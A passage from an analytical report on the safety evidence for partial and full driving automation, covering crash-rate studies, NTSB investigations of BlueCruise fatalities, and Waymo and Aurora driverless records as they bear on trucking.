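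Cicchino's check has a weakness because the mileage records didn't separate types of road. Suppose owners without ProPILOT do 30% of their driving on highways and 35% on slow roads, while owners with it do 40% and 25%. If everyone is equally safe on each kind of road, the ProPILOT cars will appear to have 29% fewer crashes on slow roads and 33% more on highways. Such a difference in where people drive could create a false benefit on slow roads and hide a real one on highways. The Nissan results therefore don't rule out a benefit from ProPILOT, but they aren't good evidence of one.

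### BMW crashes and insurance claims

Cicchino also studied BMW and Mini cars of model years 2013–17. Lane-departure crashes on highways were 11% lower with partial automation than with lane-departure prevention alone, but the confidence interval ran from 32% lower to 17% higher. Only 72 such crashes involved cars with partial automation, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

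Comparing rear-end crashes wouldn't have been fair, because BMWs with adaptive cruise control or partial automation also had better emergency braking, which could have explained any difference. Their emergency braking combined radar with a camera and, on some models, worked across the full speed range. The simpler version worked only up to 35 mph.

Better emergency braking may explain why adding adaptive cruise control was associated with fewer insurance claims. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, looked at claims for damage that drivers caused to other people's property. BMWs and Minis with collision warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims. Those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, and adding lane centring brought no further significant reduction.

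HLDI's results for Nissan changed over time. InsuranceNewsNet's *Benefits from advanced driver assistance systems are growing* gives an early estimate of 12% fewer property-damage claims with ProPILOT. The estimate was based on fewer than 9,000 insured vehicle years (one vehicle insured for one year is one vehicle year) and wasn't statistically significant. HLDI (2019) then described early evidence that ProPILOT was preventing crashes, perhaps because it encouraged drivers to use adaptive cruise control more. By 2021, HLDI found that emergency braking and collision warning were associated with 8% fewer claims on the Rogue, and that neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT reduced claims further.

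The lack of an extra reduction is weak evidence against partial automation, because insurance claims include many crashes it could not prevent. Cicchino cites an estimate that only 6% of US police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end or unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates. If drivers used partial automation for half their interstate driving and it prevented a quarter of those crashes while in use, police-reported crashes would fall by 0.75%. Claims also include many parking-lot bumps that are never reported to police, so the effect on claims would be even smaller. Long-haul trucks do more of their driving on interstates, so they could benefit more, but there seems to be no comparable crash study of trucks with partial automation.

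### Easy roads and unknown use

The safety of highways can also make partial automation look much safer than it is. In 2021, interstates accounted for 26% of US miles driven but only 10% of crashes, so they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than other roads. A system that drivers used only on interstates would therefore have a far lower crash rate than ordinary driving elsewhere, even if it did nothing to prevent crashes. Cicchino describes an analysis in which Goodall adjusted Tesla's published crash rates for the amount of freeway driving and found that the rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

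Researchers can avoid this error by comparing similar roads, but they also need to know whether the system was on. Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) had that information for a few crashes in *Analysis of Field Effects Associated with the GM Super Cruise System*. They compared Cadillacs that had Super Cruise, a hands-free system, to Cadillacs without it that had the same momentary safety features, and found no evidence of a difference in crash risk.

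The study was too small to show whether Super Cruise made driving safer. Cars with the system had eight relevant crashes on roads where it could work, and it had been in use around the time of one of them. Drivers used it for an estimated 18% of their driving on those roads, so one crash in eight is close to what we would expect if it had no effect on crash risk. Under the same assumption, there was a 20% chance that none of the eight crashes would involve it, so even that result couldn't have shown that Super Cruise was safer.

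Connected cars can supply the missing information. *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, describes two studies that collected driving data from thousands of customers' cars with Super Cruise. Cicchino reports that hard braking in the first study was less common with the system on than with adaptive cruise control or manual driving in similar conditions. This is encouraging because hard braking often follows a close call. But a supervising driver who doesn't notice a hazard won't brake hard for it, so the finding can't replace a comparison of crashes.

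Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes of vehicles with partial or higher automation. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, Espeland (2026) presents statistics from these reports as purely descriptive, with no claim about safety. To calculate crash rates from the reports, researchers would also need to know how far people drove with each system on.

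### Momentary help and continuous control

PARTS is the largest comparison of systems that correct a drifting car with systems that steer it continuously. Cars with lane-departure warning and lane-keeping assistance had 5.3% fewer single-vehicle road-departure crashes than cars with no lane system. Cars that also had lane centring had 4.4% fewer. For crashes with at least a moderate injury, the reductions were 9.2% without lane centring and 10.6% with it. The differences between the two groups are well within the margin of error, so adding continuous steering made no measurable difference. Lane-departure warning alone had no statistically significant effect.

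The contrast with emergency braking comes partly from how people use the systems. The dealership study found that most drivers leave emergency braking on, so knowing that a car has it is nearly as good as knowing it was active. With partial automation, the same records mix owners who use it every day with owners who never do. The evidence on emergency braking also includes 115,223 crashes in which an equipped car struck the vehicle ahead, compared with 73 on highways for Rogues with ProPILOT.

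IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a reasonable way to treat it until better evidence arrives, although partial automation, unlike those features, can encourage drivers to stop watching the road. The crash records support giving warnings and automatic braking to drivers who steer and control speed themselves. They don't show whether those drivers become safer or less safe when they supervise a system that does both continuously. A trucking company therefore needs a reason other than safety to buy partial automation, such as less tiring shifts, and should keep emergency braking on while drivers use it.

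## What investigations of individual crashes show

Crash records rarely show whether partial automation was on or where the driver was looking, but investigators of a single crash can often recover both from the vehicle's memory. The most detailed recent such investigation is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent US agency that determines the probable causes of accidents and recommends changes but can't make rules.

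The investigation covered two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E SUV hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph at night while running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation. Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. A truck driver supervising partial automation on an interstate can face the same hazard, and a truck needs more room to stop.

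### San Antonio: looking up too briefly

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old driver was heading home to Houston in a Ford, traveling at 74.7 mph in the center lane of Interstate 10, where the speed limit was 70 mph. The Ford hit an old Honda CR-V that was stopped in the same lane. The Honda's driver, who died, probably had a blood-alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit of 0.08, but the NTSB couldn't establish why the car had stopped. The Ford's driver had minor injuries and showed no signs of intoxication.

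The Honda wasn't hard to see. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. It was in view for 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at that speed. A car that brakes at 0.7 g after a 1.5-second reaction needs about 430 feet to stop. Another driver, whose car had no cruise control, had reached the Honda a little earlier and avoided it with a quick lane change.

BlueCruise checks the driver's gaze with a camera on the steering column. The following sequence comes from its records and from data the car had sent to Ford. The distances are based on an assumed steady speed.

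| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | 3,180 ft | Alert, after the driver had looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 8 s | 876 ft | A second alert of the same kind |
| 5.0 s | 548 ft | The driver looks at the center screen for 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 s | 394 ft | Looks at the road for 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 s | 351 ft | Looks at the screen for 1.6 seconds |
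| 1.6 s | 175 ft | Looks at the road for 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 s | 131 ft | Looks at the screen for 1 second |
| 0.2 s | 22 ft | Looks at the road until impact |

The second alert came in time, when the car was still twice its stopping distance from the Honda. A driver who looked up and kept looking had about four seconds to realise that the Honda wasn't moving. That was hard to see at 876 feet, because the Honda's image was growing only a quarter as fast as it would at 430 feet. But the driver, who was following directions to a charging station, soon looked back at the screen.

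No further alert sounded because the car's timer measured only unbroken glances away from the road. The alert sounded after 5 seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second look at the road reset the timer. A driver could therefore look elsewhere 96% of the time without triggering an alert. In the last 5 seconds before impact, the software rated the San Antonio driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The camera's one saved photograph, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows the driver's left eye apparently closed and the right partly open.

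The NTSB calculates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The total covers a slightly longer period, because it includes the whole glance before the first alert, and that glance must have begun 34 to 37 seconds before the crash. Either way, the total contradicts the driver's statement to Ford that they were "definitely paying attention to the road".

A stricter timer might have helped. To earn top marks from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, a system must also warn a driver who looks away for a total of 10 seconds in any 30. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the count, and none of this driver's last three looks was that long. But the driver had already heard two alerts in half a minute, and might have responded to a third with only another brief look.

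The NTSB concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise led the driver to become distracted, likely by the navigation system, and that this distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It also found that the Honda's position in the lane and the car's failure to detect the Honda contributed.

### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old was driving a Ford at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both the other drivers died. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

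The Ford's driver was drunk. NTSB estimated a blood-alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, based on a hospital test three and a half hours later.

The monitoring system recorded with high confidence that this driver watched the road for all of the last 5 seconds, but the photograph shows the driver holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car. Whenever that person looked at a phone held there, the system recorded a look through the windshield. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it can't capture anything between the wheel and the windshield.

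The NTSB couldn't examine the phone, and call records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, so the agency says only that phone use was likely. The test with the second person is stronger evidence, because it shows that the system would have missed a phone in that position whether or not this driver was using one.

Speed mattered more in this crash than in the San Antonio one. The road's curve and crest hid the stopped cars until a driver was about 524 feet away. The table shows how long a driver could have delayed reacting and still stopped in time, under the same braking and reaction assumptions as before.

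| Vehicle | Speed | Total stopping distance | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 45 mph | 196 ft | 5.0 s |
| Car | 72 mph | 410 ft | 1.1 s |
| Loaded truck | 45 mph | 234 ft | 4.4 s |
| Loaded truck | 72 mph | 510 ft | 0.1 s |

At 72 mph, even an attentive truck driver would have had almost no margin. The actual margins may have been even smaller, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them. The Ford's main recorder kept only the last 2 seconds before impact, so NTSB couldn't tell when the stopped cars had come into view. NTSB's finding that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to respond is therefore more convincing for a driver at the speed limit than for one at 72 mph. The Genesis driver avoided the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers.

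BlueCruise can follow posted speed limits if the driver turns that function on, and the driver can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB infers that the function was off because the car was 27 mph over the limit. Even with it on, the Ford could have been doing 65 mph in a work zone. The NTSB blames the crash on the driver's impairment, distraction and overreliance on the system, with the speed and Ford's lax speed control as contributing factors.

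### Why the cars did not brake

The Ford had two functions that could slow it, but one of them, adaptive cruise control, would not have done so in this crash. Ford designed it not to respond, at speeds above 65 mph, to any vehicle its sensors have not detected moving, because at long range they can misidentify a sign or an overpass as a stopped car.

Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars and had no such cut-off, but it would act only at the highest of six confidence levels, combining radar and camera data. In Philadelphia, the system first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, 49 feet away, at the lowest confidence level. A forward collision warning followed within the last 0.2 seconds, if it sounded at all. The forward camera's image from 1 second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead, but the software had not recognised it as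 a hazard. In San Antonio, the main recorder saved no data, and nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda.

Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current systems of this kind to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. Drivers had no easy way to learn this. The owner's manual tells them to watch the road at all times and warns of weaker performance in the dark, but it doesn't mention that cruise control doesn't respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. A driver who had seen the car stop smoothly behind traffic at 50 mph could reasonably have expected the same at 75. In terms of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, the driver was answerable for a limit that Ford's engineers understood but the driver may never have known about.

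Newer cars should do better, because from September 2029 a US standard will require nearly all new light vehicles to avoid a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including in the dark. At higher speeds they must still brake automatically, but the standard sets no maximum impact speed. NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. It cites research estimating that the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end crash is 76% for an impact at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. The standard doesn't cover heavy trucks. A loaded truck traveling at 65 mph that began braking at the same point, 146 feet away, would hit at about 45 mph.

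The theory of overreliance predicts crashes like these two, in which the driver and the system both missed a stopped car. The NTSB found a similar pattern in earlier Tesla crashes. Before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. In a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on a phone. According to the NTSB, every partial-automation crash it had investigated before the two stopped-car crashes involved inattention due to overreliance.

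### What NTSB recommended and how Ford responded

In letters dated April 2026, the NTSB (2026) made six new recommendations. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how manufacturers should build partial automation. It asked NHTSA to require that cars with such systems automatically notify the manufacturer after a serious crash, record what the system was doing, and monitor drivers in a way that adds up short glances and can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone. It asked Ford to improve its monitoring in the same way, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running, and allow less speeding.

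All six concern passenger vehicles, but NTSB has made a separate recommendation to NHTSA about driver monitoring in vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The request for better records would matter just as much for trucks. Ford had to get a special tool from a supplier to read the monitoring data, and without Ford's help neither NTSB nor the police could have confirmed that BlueCruise was on. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash, and is extending the rule to commercial vehicles.

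Ford emphasised that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). But the system did not protect drivers even when it worked as designed. Cruise control ignored the stopped cars because Ford had designed it to, and the monitoring timer also worked as intended.

A Ford statement quoted by ArcaMax called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents". The Ford driver in Philadelphia was drunk, but NTSB ruled out intoxication for the Ford driver in San Antonio, where the drunk driver was in the stationary Honda. Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with the updated version of BlueCruise, according to Reuters reporter Shepardson. Shepardson also reported that NHTSA had three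 investigations of the system pending at the end of March 2026.

Ford had some warning of the problem. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes company documents from 2018–19 in which some drivers testing the technology stopped watching the road or failed to respond to prompts to take over. Ford says it improved the displays and alerts before the launch in 2021. It also says BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. That may be true, but the difficulty is keeping drivers attentive while the system is on.

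### Safety drivers as the last safeguard

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, is the best-known test of whether people paid to supervise an automated driving system do it better than ordinary car owners. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental system for driverless operation, with one safety driver aboard.

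The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification, from vehicle to other object to bicycle, and so failed to predict that the person would cross its path. When it detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do to reduce false activations. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was in control, so that the two would not interfere with each other. The only backup left was the safety driver, who was looking down at a phone streaming a television show.

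The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its safety drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had earlier cut its crews from two people to one. This driver was paid to watch the road but did not keep watching it, and the company had removed most of the safeguards that might have compensated. The case is not evidence that safety drivers usually behave this way.

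In April 2022, a tractor-trailer operated by TuSimple, a company developing driverless trucks, suddenly steered left and hit a concrete barrier on Interstate 10 near Tucson, Arizona. It was travelling at about 65 mph with a safety driver aboard. Nobody was seriously hurt. According to an internal company report that The Wall Street Journal described that August, someone had switched the system on without properly restarting it, and the truck carried out a steering command that was about two and a half minutes old. TuSimple blamed human error, but outside engineers asked why the software would obey such an old command.

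The safety driver's attention may have made little difference in that crash. If a truck in the middle of its lane suddenly steers left at 0.2 g (an illustrative figure), it crosses the line in about 0.7 seconds and has moved 7 feet sideways after 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time. A driver with both hands on the wheel could resist sooner, which supports keeping hands on the wheel, but software that blocks the command is a better safeguard against such an abrupt fault. The public evidence is also much weaker than for the Ford crashes because it comes from the company's own analysis and doesn't establish what the safety driver was doing.

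### A driver who overrode the system

A driver who can correct a system can also override it when it is right. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a crash in Katy, Texas, on June 19, 2026. A 44-year-old driver had engaged Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a partial automation system, on a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit. The driver then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and the car hit a house at more than 70 mph. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* reports that a 76-year-old woman inside the house died.

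The driver's account differed from the car's data. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police of passing out while using Autopilot, and that investigators found phone searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Without the car's data, the crash might have been recorded as a failure of automation.

The data show that the accelerator was fully pressed, but not why. The driver may have wanted to go faster, mistaken one pedal for the other, or lost consciousness with a foot on the accelerator. The searches fit the first explanation without proving it, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. If the driver did lose consciousness, the crash would have less to do with a bad decision than with a system that responds to the accelerator even when the driver is unconscious.

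A loaded truck gains speed far more slowly than an electric car, so a driver who makes the same mistake has more time to correct it. But trucks have the same underlying weakness, because UN Regulation 131 lets drivers cancel emergency braking in the same way.

### Trucks that brake for nothing

Ford's cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed to avoid false braking, a problem many truck drivers complain about. In 2023, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Daimler trucks, including Freightliners, after 18 complaints that emergency braking had activated with nothing in the way. By 2025, the agency had listed 347 reports.

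Such an inquiry differs from a crash investigation because it concerns a possible defect in a whole group of vehicles, and most of the incidents leave no wreckage. The main evidence is often the driver's description, which can be wrong about the cause even when the truck did brake. Grove and colleagues found that some trucks brake for a real vehicle that poses no immediate danger, and others for a wrong or nonexistent target. A driver could honestly describe either as braking for nothing, but the remedies differ. A truck that detects an object that isn't there needs better sensing, while one that brakes unnecessarily for a car turning off the road needs better prediction or a later braking threshold.

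The Ford and Freightliner cases illustrate opposite risks in choosing how early a system should act. Investigators will tend to favour earlier braking if they look only at fatal crashes, and later braking if they look only at complaints.

### What a single crash can establish

A good investigation can show how a failure unfolded and which safeguard needed to work. The glance-by-glance record from San Antonio shows a specific flaw, the 0.2-second reset, that crash statistics could not have revealed. One well-documented case is enough to justify fixing such a flaw.

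Investigations of individual crashes can't show how often drivers fail to catch a system's errors. If a system misses 100 hazards and the supervising driver catches 99 of them, investigators will see one crash in which the driver failed. They will see the same if the system misses two hazards and the driver catches one. The NTSB found an inattentive driver in every partial-automation crash it investigated, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attentive driver would usually have prevented the crash, leaving nothing to investigate. Wang and Zhou's recordings of takeovers have the opposite gap, since they leave out drivers who failed to step in.

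Adding up reported crashes doesn't solve this, because manufacturers don't hear about all of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB called. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 reports of crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the national total, while Ford filed 35. Tesla's cars automatically send the company much more crash data, so the gap doesn't establish a difference in safety.

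Ford's figures show how misleading a rate based on such reports could be. Ford says drivers have travelled more than half a billion miles with BlueCruise, and it has reported three fatal crashes. That is at most 0.6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, well below the 1.53 for passenger vehicles generally. But hands-free BlueCruise works only on limited-access highways, which are much safer than other roads, and nobody knows how many crashes are missing from the count.

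For the same reason, the two crashes can't support Homendy's broader statement that these systems are "convenience features rather than safety enhancements" (quoted in Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*). NTSB bases that view partly on Cicchino's study of Nissans and BMWs. NTSB says the study found no lower crash rates with partial automation, but the study left the question open.

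Hardly anyone investigates the crashes that supervising drivers prevent, though these would be the most useful cases. A trucking company could start by saving the video and sensor data whenever a driver takes over from partial automation, and having someone other than the manufacturer judge what the truck would have done if the driver hadn't.

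## How driverless vehicles compare with assisted drivers

If people are poor at supervising automation, a company can try to build trucks that don't need a supervisor. A driverless truck can't fall asleep, get drunk or look at a phone, and its sensors cover every direction at once. A good enough system is also safer without a supervisor who might wrongly override it, according to the earlier backup calculation. Drivers assisted by warnings and emergency braking still make many errors. In Teoh's study, trucks with emergency braking had only 12% fewer crashes overall. If driverless trucks did much better than that, more people would die if drivers were kept in charge, most of them in other vehicles.

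This is the most serious objection to keeping a driver, and the best evidence for it comes from robotaxis.

### Waymo's robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis in several American cities. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas. The data cover 2021 to 2024 and exclude interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't use them at the time.

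Company crash reports were hard to compare with reports of human drivers' crashes because companies had to tell NHTSA about almost any contact, while people leave around half of all crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. Of 736 crashes involving all companies' Level 4 vehicles, they kept 159, including the doubtful cases, and 64 of those involved Waymo's driverless cars.

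| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75%) |
| Crashes with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89%) |
| Single-vehicle crashes | 0.08 | 0.54 | 85% lower (60% to 94%) |
| Hitting the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98%) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |

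The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about which crashes to count. If they had counted all 372 crashes of driverless Waymos on public roads, Waymo's rate would have been 83% higher than the human drivers'. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. If Waymo's driverless crashes followed that pattern, police were involved in about 83 of them, which would still put Waymo's rate 59% below the human drivers'.

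Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives an overall reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities doesn't explain the result. Differences in the types of street might explain some of it, since nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes.

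Part of the 81% injury reduction also comes from empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had nobody in it, so there were fewer people to hurt. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as the ones with people aboard, the reduction would be about 74%. For freight, having nobody aboard is a real but limited benefit, because most people who die in large-truck crashes are outside the truck.

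No Waymo had a fatal crash in the study period. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over 50 million miles, so there was a one-in-three chance of seeing none even if Waymo's cars were no safer.

The human drivers included drunk, tired and distracted ones, in both old and new vehicles. Even if emergency braking on all their vehicles had halved every kind of rear-end crash in the human figures, Waymo's overall crash rate would still have been about 63% lower. A sober, attentive driver with emergency braking might match Waymo, but the study has no such group. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how people drive on average rather than how well a person could drive.

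The same records include another 25 police-reportable Waymo crashes that happened with a person supervising, but they are not enough to show whether a supervisor makes an automated vehicle safer. Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate a supervised crash rate to compare with the driverless one. Even with the supervised mileage, the comparison would be difficult because companies tend to use safety drivers in new places and with new software.

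Waymo also doesn't represent every driverless company, and companies with good records have more reason to release their figures. Cruise, a rival that General Motors owned, had 41 police-reportable crashes while operating without drivers. It stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise's crash rate can't be calculated in the same way as Waymo's because Cruise didn't publish comparable mileage.

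### What carries over to a loaded truck

Some of the advantage should carry over to trucks, because a computer doesn't get drunk or drowsy in either a truck or a taxi. But truck drivers drive drunk less often to begin with, and Waymo's record comes from much lower speeds. Only one of its 64 crashes began with the car traveling at 45 mph or more, and in 28 the car was standing still.

Faster reactions also help a truck on the highway proportionally less than a car in the city. Suppose a computer starts braking 0.5 seconds after a hazard appears, instead of the 1.5 seconds assumed earlier for a driver. At 25 mph, this cuts a car's stopping distance by 43%, from 85 feet to 48. At 65 mph, it cuts a loaded truck's by only 22%, from 425 feet to 330, because the truck covers most of that distance after the brakes are applied. The truck's sensors must therefore recognise a stopped vehicle from much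 further away than a taxi's need to on a city street.

Waymo's move to freeways shows that a good record in town doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. The company started freeway service in 2025, paused it in May 2026 over problems in construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives those dates and Waymo's reply that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

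California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A person might also drive into a closed work zone, but three drivers are less likely to make the same mistake in the same place. Every vehicle in a driverless fleet can share a flaw, and a good correction can reach all of them, but in this case the incidents recurred after Waymo made changes.

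Crash counts are much less informative than crash rates. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by November 19. That could simply reflect how much of the autonomous driving Waymo does. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per million miles fell.

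### The record of driverless trucks

Aurora, a Pittsburgh company, has the largest published record for driverless trucks on American highways. It began running trucks between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, and later added night driving and a route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Aurora (2026) reported 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026, with no collisions that it attributed to its system. By then it had approved routes to Phoenix and Laredo. The trip between Fort Worth and Phoenix is about 1,000 miles, which is farther than a lone human driver may legally drive without an extended rest, so a system that doesn't tire should have an advantage there.

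Bad weather limited Aurora's driverless runs in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. The company has since approved its trucks for rain, fog and heavy wind, but didn't mention snow or ice in its announcement. Staying parked in a storm is sensible, but it means the fair comparison is with human drivers in good weather on the same highways, rather than with all truck driving.

Some "driverless" trucks have had a person in the cab. Trucking Dive reported that the truck maker Paccar asked for an observer on board because it was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora had passed 100,000 driverless miles and was still planning its first trucks without an observer, so somebody was probably in the cab for many of its first 250,000 miles. In its second-quarter results, Aurora (2026) reported that a second fleet was running without a person behind the wheel, and put the total at "hundreds of thousands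 of driverless miles", again with no collisions attributed to the system.

Aurora had built just over 20 new driverless trucks by the end of October 2026 and expected to have 200 in operation by the end of the year, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. To build the other 180 in the remaining nine weeks, the company would have had to average 20 a week, a rate it expected to reach only in early December. Aurora hopes to have 30,000 trucks on the road by 2030.

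Other companies have published less. Kodiak runs driverless trucks that carry sand to oil and gas sites in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Aurora's later contract there as the first to haul such sand autonomously on public roads, which implies that Kodiak's runs were off public roads. By October 2026, Kodiak's founder was talking about prioritizing highways, according to FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026). Daimler and its partner Torc aim to launch commercially in 2027.

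PlusAI, another developer, reports more than six million autonomous miles. That total can be added to Aurora's only if the trucks had no safety driver, because a safety driver may have prevented crashes.

People can also help driverless trucks and taxis remotely. Waymo uses remote assistance, and NHTSA's crash database doesn't distinguish between staff who advise a vehicle and staff who steer it. The Canadian truck developer Waabi rules out remote steering because of connection delays. At 65 mph, a truck travels 48 feet during a half-second delay. Waabi's remote staff give only general guidance, while the truck makes the urgent decisions. This is close to the division of work that Bainbridge's argument supports.

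### How many miles are enough

Suppose a type of crash happens to human drivers at a rate of *r* per mile. If driverless trucks were only as safe, the chance that they would cover *M* miles without such a crash would be:

P(no crash) = e^(−r × M)

Showing a lower rate with 95% confidence requires this chance to be at most 5%, so *M* must be about 3 ÷ *r*. At IIHS's older figure of 1.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, trucks would have to drive 230 million miles without a fatal crash. At NHTSA's 2024 rate of 1.58, they would need 190 million.

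Those distances are the minimum. A truck twice as safe as average would have only a 22% chance of covering 190 million miles without a fatal crash. The last column of the table allows for some crashes and gives the mileage needed for about an 80% chance of showing that such a truck is safer than average.

| Type of crash | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no crash | Miles needed if twice as safe |
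|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal, older IIHS rate | 1.3 | 230 million | 1.5 billion |
| Fatal, NHTSA rate for 2024 | 1.58 | 190 million | 1.2 billion |
| Injury, on highways | 33 | 9 million | 58 million |
| Police-reportable, on highways | 100 | 3 million | 19 million |

The last row uses the crash rate from Teoh's study of fleet trucks. Some of those trucks had collision warnings or emergency braking, which makes them a useful comparison. The injury row assumes that a third of those crashes hurt someone.

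Aurora's first 250,000 miles fall far short of all these figures. An average truck would have had a 99.6% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash, and a fleet truck like those in Teoh's study a 78% chance of covering it without any reportable crash. Aurora also counts only the collisions it attributes to its own system, whereas the human rates include crashes that other people caused. If a quarter of fatal truck crashes were attributable to the truck, a company counting only those would need to drive about 760 million miles without one.

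If each driverless truck covered 200,000 miles a year, a fleet of 200 would take nearly five years to reach 190 million miles. A fleet of 30,000 would take less than two weeks, but the company would have to put all 30,000 trucks on the road before it had that evidence. The required distance also grows if the comparison is limited to interstates, where human drivers have fewer fatal crashes. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but Aurora released four major versions of its software in its first year, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

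A difference can show up much sooner in injury crashes than in deaths. The 50 million miles in the Waymo study were enough to show a large reduction in injuries but not in deaths. For trucks, though, fewer injury crashes wouldn't necessarily mean fewer deaths, because a system might avoid hundreds of low-speed collisions and still, very occasionally, fail to recognise a stopped car at 65 mph.

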